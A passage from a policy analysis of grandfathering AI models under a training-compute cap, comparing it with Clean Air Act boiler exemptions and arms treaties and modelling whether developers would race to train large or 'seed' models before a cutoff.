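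The rule failed because it conflicted with the statute. It never took effect, so nobody knows whether a 20% limit would have worked. The wording of a compute cap could cause the same problem. If a treaty forbade "any" further training of a grandfathered model, a regulator might be unable to add an allowance for repairs later, so the drafters would have to write one into the treaty.

### What the exemption did to old plants

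When Congress adopted the 1977 amendments, it expected most exempted plants to close after about 30 years of service. Bialek and colleagues report that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Their survival alone does not show that the exemption kept them open, since an old boiler might have remained profitable without it.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, estimates the exemption's effect using data on both state and federal sulphur rules. It finds that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. These figures imply an annual retirement rate of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If both rates stayed constant, half of the boilers would retire within 17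 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

The cost to society is less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put it at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 draft gave up to $65 billion. Both versions found that the exemption kept old boilers running longer and more intensively. The draft also found a weaker effect in states with their own strict sulphur rules, which suggests that limits on how owners use exempted equipment can reduce the advantage of owning it.

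Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption a "tragic flaw" in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). Stricter limits on upgrades might not have corrected it. Bushnell and Wolfram found in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012) that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at plants at risk of losing their exemption but had no discernible effect on their emissions. Freezing a grandfathered AI model would likewise prevent improvements without reducing any harm the model already does.

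### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A navy had to rebuild each battleship separately. The United States could keep 18 capital ships after completing two that were under construction, so the treaty allowed it to add at most 54,000 tons to them, about 10% of their combined tonnage. A developer, by contrast, can train a model once and install the improved version on every server that runs the old one, so limiting the additions to each copy does not limit the total improvement. Ships and missiles also had owners who could account for them, unlike the scattered copies of an open-weight model.

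Upgrades to physical equipment also produce evidence that outsiders can observe. Bulges make a ship visibly wider, a modified missile needs test flights, and a plant's emissions can be measured at the chimney. SALT II used this by requiring some weapons to have externally observable differences from similar ones under other limits. Two versions of an AI model have no exterior to compare, and although customers may notice better answers, a developer can keep an improved version for its own use. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips during training, because the finished model contains no reliable record of the computation that produced it.

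The older percentages are also poor guides to an AI allowance. Capping growth in a missile's dimensions at 5% limits how much more it can carry, though its accuracy can still improve. But for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 5% of its base model's pretraining compute would have covered all the reinforcement learning.

Boilers wear out, so regulators have to distinguish the maintenance that keeps them running from improvement. A model file does not deteriorate, so a freeze is easier to justify. But an exempted boiler could keep its cost advantage for decades because every new competitor had to pay for a scrubber. A frozen Large would lose its lead much sooner as algorithms improved. The right to upgrade would therefore be worth more to Large's developer than it was to the owner of an old power plant.

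## Whether the right to keep training rewards a race before the cutoff

Congress exempted boilers that owners had already built, but developers who see a compute cap coming could still train a large model in time for it to be grandfathered. The argument that they would do so has four premises: a developer can greatly improve a grandfathered model after the cutoff, a bigger model gains more from later training, the rule does not restrict that training, and developers know all this in advance. If all four are true, every developer who can afford it has a reason to train the largest possible model before the cutoff.

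### Four premises and their weak points

The best-supported claim is that later training can improve an existing model, as Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 shows. *We're not ready*, an older forum post about pausing AI, argues that even a model slightly bigger than the best existing ones adds risk, because if someone stole its weights and spread them, later post-training could make it more dangerous.

But new models would improve too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that a cap as low as the compute used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogues, and that a limit of eight H100s would have had a similar effect. Developers of new models would therefore keep getting more from the FLOP they were allowed. This objection only partly succeeds, because the owner of a grandfathered model could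 adopt many of the same innovations.

The second premise has some support from RL experiments, in which small models with more pretraining improved faster. But *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that size matters less and less. In the paper's model, each further increase in training compute brings a smaller gain, so even a company that scales its models exponentially faster than others eventually has little advantage. The paper assumes that networks learn to predict text from a fixed source, which describes pretraining better than RL. A cap would also weaken the effect, because diminishing returns help a smaller company most while it can keep adding compute, and a newcomer at the cap can't.

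The third premise is wrong about most of the detailed proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with numerical caps. Scher and colleagues' draft strictly limits post-training, and Miotti's would put it under licensing or monitoring. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds the compute for fine-tuning, and for preparing the data, to the base model's total, so a model already above the proposal's limit of 10^27 FLOP could not be trained further. It also counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total of a student distilled from it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a stricter pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes it as reserving all compute for serving customers, with none allowed for training or improving models. Legislators might write a looser rule, but grandfathering a model does not require them to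 allow unrestricted later training.

Developers can foresee some kind of limit. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and Amodei has since asked Congress for the power to halt dangerous development. But developers can't foresee the number. The caps in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Large, with 5×10^26 FLOP, would be 500 times over the lowest cap. Under the highest cap, anyone could train its equal after the cutoff, so its developer would have gained nothing by finishing early.

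Few sources directly discuss what companies would do before a cap begins. Finke considers the end of a temporary cap, when developers who were confident it would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for larger training, and governments might need additional restrictions to stop them. The same reasoning applies to the months before a cap begins. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal forum conversation from 2026, a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra claims that any real threat of regulation would immediately scatter chips into grey and black markets. Companies would then be racing to hide hardware rather than to train with it, and antra gives no evidence that this would happen.

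### What each rule rewards

A drafter can't rely on any of these premises being false, so this section considers what companies would gain if all four were true. The results are derived from the rules and a few assumptions, not from evidence of how companies behave.

Let C be the compute a developer uses on a model before the cutoff, K the cap and A a fixed allowance. Because a developer can always train a new model up to K after the cutoff, the largest lawful total is the greater of K and the total the exemption permits. The table uses K = 10^26 FLOP and A = 10^25 FLOP, and also shows the effect of doubling C.

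| Rule | Largest lawful total | Middle | Middle, doubled | Large | Large, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or cumulative cap | max(K, C) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 5×10^26 | 10^27 |
| Fixed allowance | max(K, C + A) | 10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 5.1×10^26 | 1.01×10^27 |
| One-third allowance | max(K, 4C/3) | 10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 6.7×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 |
| Full exemption | The developer's budget | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

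Under the first three rules, only companies that can get near or past the cap before the cutoff have a reason to race. Middle's developer gains nothing from the exemption, because a new model could use at least as much compute. Extra training before the cutoff gives an advantage only once the model reaches the cap under a freeze, 90% of the cap under the fixed allowance, or 75% under the one-third allowance. Beyond that point, each additional FLOP raises the lawful total by one FLOP under a freeze or a fixed allowance, and by one and a third under the one-third allowance.

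Large's developer has a strong reason to race even under a freeze, because doubling the model's training compute before the cutoff doubles the total the model may have afterwards, and nobody else can lawfully match it. Most of the reward for racing therefore comes from the right to keep using a model above the cap, which the developer has even if further training is banned.

However, FLOP totals exaggerate the differences in capability. A common simplification is that capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds the same amount. On this assumption, a developer's lead over a newcomer, measured in doublings, is log₂(lawful total ÷ K). The next table separates the reward for having a grandfathered model from the reward for making it bigger. Under the full exemption, the figures are for a developer that can afford another 10^27 FLOP after the cutoff.

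| Rule | Lead from having Middle | Added by doubling Middle | Lead from having Large | Added by doubling Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or cumulative cap | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Fixed allowance | 0 | 0.14 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| One-third allowance | 0 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 1.00 |
| Full exemption, 10^27 FLOP later | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.91 | 0.42 |

A one-third allowance multiplies the compute of every model above the cap by 4/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.42 doublings, whatever the model's size. It increases the reward for getting past the cap but doesn't change the reward for doubling a model already past it. A fixed allowance A adds log₂(1 + A/C) doublings to a model with compute C. This gain falls as the model grows, from 0.14 doublings for a model at the cap to 0.03 for Large.

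Full exemption has opposite effects on the two rewards. If the developer can add B FLOP later, doubling the model beforehand brings

log₂((2C + B) ÷ (C + B))

doublings, which approaches zero as B grows. Having a grandfathered model becomes very valuable, because it is the only way to train past the cap, but its size at the cutoff matters much less. The effect is stronger if developers keep acquiring chips. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. A developer who used 5×10^26 FLOP on Large in the last year before the cutoff could then use 2×10^27 in the first year afterwards and 8×10^27 in the second. Doubling Large beforehand would raise the final total by less than 5%.

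Gan shows more generally why a delay matters little when compute grows this fast. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Under a cap that fully exempts old models, laboratories would keep this option only for those models. Gan's growth rate may be too high here, because companies might buy fewer chips if a cap limited how they could use them.

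### How long a bigger model stays ahead

A lead in training compute is temporary if algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one doubling of training compute keeps a frozen Large ahead of new models for another 7.6 months. If efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, the doubling adds two months. By MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, doubling Large's training compute would cost about $500 million. Whether a few more months in the lead are worth that depends on how much customers would pay for the best available model.

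Companies already race to build bigger models without a cap, so the incentives under a cap should be compared with those in the current race. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year (the rate Epoch AI used in 2023), doubling a model's training compute gives a company a lead of 3.3 months. A cap would stop rivals from catching up by using more compute, so that lead would last more than twice as long. A big model would therefore be more valuable than it is today even if grandfathered models could not be trained further.

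Two measures that would make a cap more effective after the cutoff would also increase the reward for rushing before it. The first is restricting algorithms research, as Scher and colleagues propose. If algorithms stopped improving, a frozen Large would stay ahead for as long as the cap remained in force. The second is defining the cap by performance instead of FLOP, which would hold new models at a fixed level of ability, so no newcomer could ever overtake Large. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft of California's SB 1047 used a similar test, covering any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

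### Cheap models trained for their exempt status

Under a full exemption, a developer doesn't need a large model at the cutoff, since it could enlarge a small one afterwards. Small would cost about a million dollars to train, 1/500 as much as Large. With another 10^27 FLOP after the cutoff, Small would give its developer a lead of 3.32 doublings over a newcomer, or 85% of the 3.91 doublings Large would give.

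A developer could get an exempt model even more cheaply than by training Small. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would cost around $10,000, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could produce about 350 of them in a day. These would be seed models, meaning models trained only because they will be exempt. The developer could vary their sizes and designs, then choose the most promising after the cutoff.

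A developer might also set up a very large network and barely train it. Training 10 trillion parameters on one pass over 10 million tokens takes 6×10^20 FLOP, or 15 seconds on the same cluster. The resulting model would be useless, but if the exemption covered any network with trained parameters, its owner would have the right to finish training it later.

Seed models would defeat the purpose of the cap without causing a race for size. Even a small firm could train a few before the cutoff and sell them afterward to a developer that hadn't trained its own, unless the exemption was limited to the original owner.

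A limit on each run would leave seed models just as useful, because it doesn't restrict total compute across runs. A drafter could try to exclude seed models by exempting only models that had customers at the cutoff, but a developer could get around this by releasing its seed models for a few weeks. Counting cumulative compute is simpler. Under a freeze, a cumulative cap or either kind of allowance, a seed model is worth no more than a new model, which anyone may train.

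### What kind of model a developer would rush to finish

The logarithmic model assumes that a FLOP of later training does the same for every base. If RL brings larger gains to a stronger base, even a small fixed allowance rewards size. Suppose that the permitted RL is worth R doublings of pretraining compute to a model at the cap, and that this value changes by a fraction e for each doubling of the base. Doubling the base before the cutoff then brings

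1 + e × R

doublings. With R at 2 and e at 0.2, that is 1.4, so the right to do RL later makes it 40% more rewarding to double the base. If a stronger base has less left to learn, e is negative. At −0.2, the reward falls to 0.6.

Nobody has measured e for a model near Large's size, and it probably differs between subjects. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that e is positive on hard tasks and negative on easy tasks that the model has nearly mastered. There may also be a threshold size above which a base model succeeds at a dangerous task often enough for RL to work. A small allowance would then be worth far more to a model just above the threshold than to one just below it.

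In Liew and Kato's experiments, the saturation effect was pronounced only when they enlarged the network, so only a developer who plans to enlarge a model has much reason to avoid overtraining it first. Saturation therefore gives other developers little reason to choose the opposite strategy, which is to train a large network only lightly before the cutoff so that later training will do more.

A better reason for light training is to balance network size and data in the finished model. Large has about 21 training tokens per parameter. Suppose its developer wants to finish with that ratio and expects to add another 5×10^26 FLOP after the cutoff. The finished model would have 2.8 trillion parameters and 59 trillion training tokens. Before the cutoff, the developer would use the first 5×10^26 FLOP on this bigger network, which is enough for 29 trillion tokens, or about ten per parameter.

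The effect depends on the allowance. With a third of Large's compute still to come, the same calculation gives a network 15% bigger than Large. With a fixed allowance of 10^25 FLOP, the network would be only 1% bigger, and under a freeze the developer would have no reason to change the plan. A lightly trained model would also be risky, because regulators could later withdraw the allowance and leave the developer with a network that costs 40% more to run per token and has had too little training for its size. Shen and colleagues' results are another argument against training a bigger network lightly, since additional pretraining data sped up RL more than network size did.

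### Chips, time and the most useful length of run

A developer who wanted to rush would first run short of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 145 days to train Large and another 145 days to double the model's training compute. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI took about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A developer with less than four months' notice would have to use the chips it already had.

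A developer racing the cutoff could take some of the chips it needs from other work. In Gan's scenario, half of a laboratory's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Moving everything to capability research would only double the compute for that research, and the company would lose its customers' business and stop its safety research. A single training run could more than double, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs make up a minority of spending on research compute. But much of the remaining spending goes to experiments, and a developer who skipped them would be more likely to waste the final run.

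With long notice, the problem is when to start. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer who waits can use better algorithms and hardware. The central estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together these improvements multiply the value of a dollar by 4.05 a year. If a run keeps the methods and hardware it started with, the best length for a given end date is

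1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Suppose a developer learns of a cutoff 18 months ahead. It could start at once and train for the full 18 months, or wait nine and a half months and train for the remaining eight and a half. In this simple model, the later run has about 1.4 times the effective compute of the early one. Epoch AI notes that developers can add new chips during a run, which reduces the advantage of waiting but doesn't remove it, because the early run would still depend on older algorithms.

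A proportional allowance would distort this decision. The 18-month run would have less effective compute but about 1.7 times as many FLOP on record. If the rule allowed further training equal to a third of the recorded total, that run's developer would receive an allowance about 1.7 times as large. Unlike a fixed allowance, this would reward companies for starting early and training inefficiently.

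The need for more data would slow a rush less than the need for more chips, because Large's developer could double the model's training compute by training it again on the same text. New RL tasks would take time to build and check, but a developer could leave that work until after the cutoff if the rule permitted later RL.

### The risk of losing the exemption

A company that trains a bigger model to get the exemption is betting that the exemption will last. Scher and colleagues propose that governments control the use of a model, as well as its training, if it could cause a catastrophe merely by running or could automate much of AI development. A bigger model is more likely to fit one of these descriptions and lose its exemption.

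In the logarithmic model, a freeze gives Large a lead of 2.32 doublings and a model twice its size a lead of 3.32. If regulators withdrew the exemption, the developer would have to start again at the cap with no lead. If Large is certain to keep its exemption, doubling it raises the expected lead only if the doubled model has at least a roughly 70% chance of keeping its own, because 2.32 ÷ 3.32 is 0.70. The cost of the extra training would raise this break-even point. A credible statement that regulators will test every grandfathered model, and may order it shut down, would therefore discourage a race more than a small cut in the training allowance would.

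### Setting the date

Advance notice of a cutoff gives developers time to rush, and some proposals would give them a lot of notice. Scher and colleagues want to introduce their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures, and each stage would make the final cap more predictable. In Aguirre's example, the US executive branch starts by asking companies to stop "any new AI training runs" that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and a licensing system follows within about a year. That would leave little time for a rush, but a developer could argue that a run already in progress wasn't new and keep extending it. A drafter would have to specify whether unfinished runs must stop and whether their latest checkpoints count as existing models.

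Developers could also exploit the time between the start of a ban and the start of inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to locate and register their chip clusters. In that time, a developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 4×10^26 FLOP, four times the hypothetical cap. The developer might then claim that the model predated the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest data centres within days or weeks, which would leave less time for this. Requiring companies to submit a digital fingerprint of every exempt model on the first day would make a false date much harder to defend.

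The most direct way to prevent a rush is to exempt only models that existed before governments announced the cap. A company that finished a larger model after the announcement would then have to switch it off. This would be hard on companies with expensive runs in progress, and developers could still act on rumours before the announcement. Governments may also disagree about the date. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An immediate freeze would preserve that lead, while a cutoff seven months later would give Chinese developers time to reach the current American level but also give American developers time to move further ahead.
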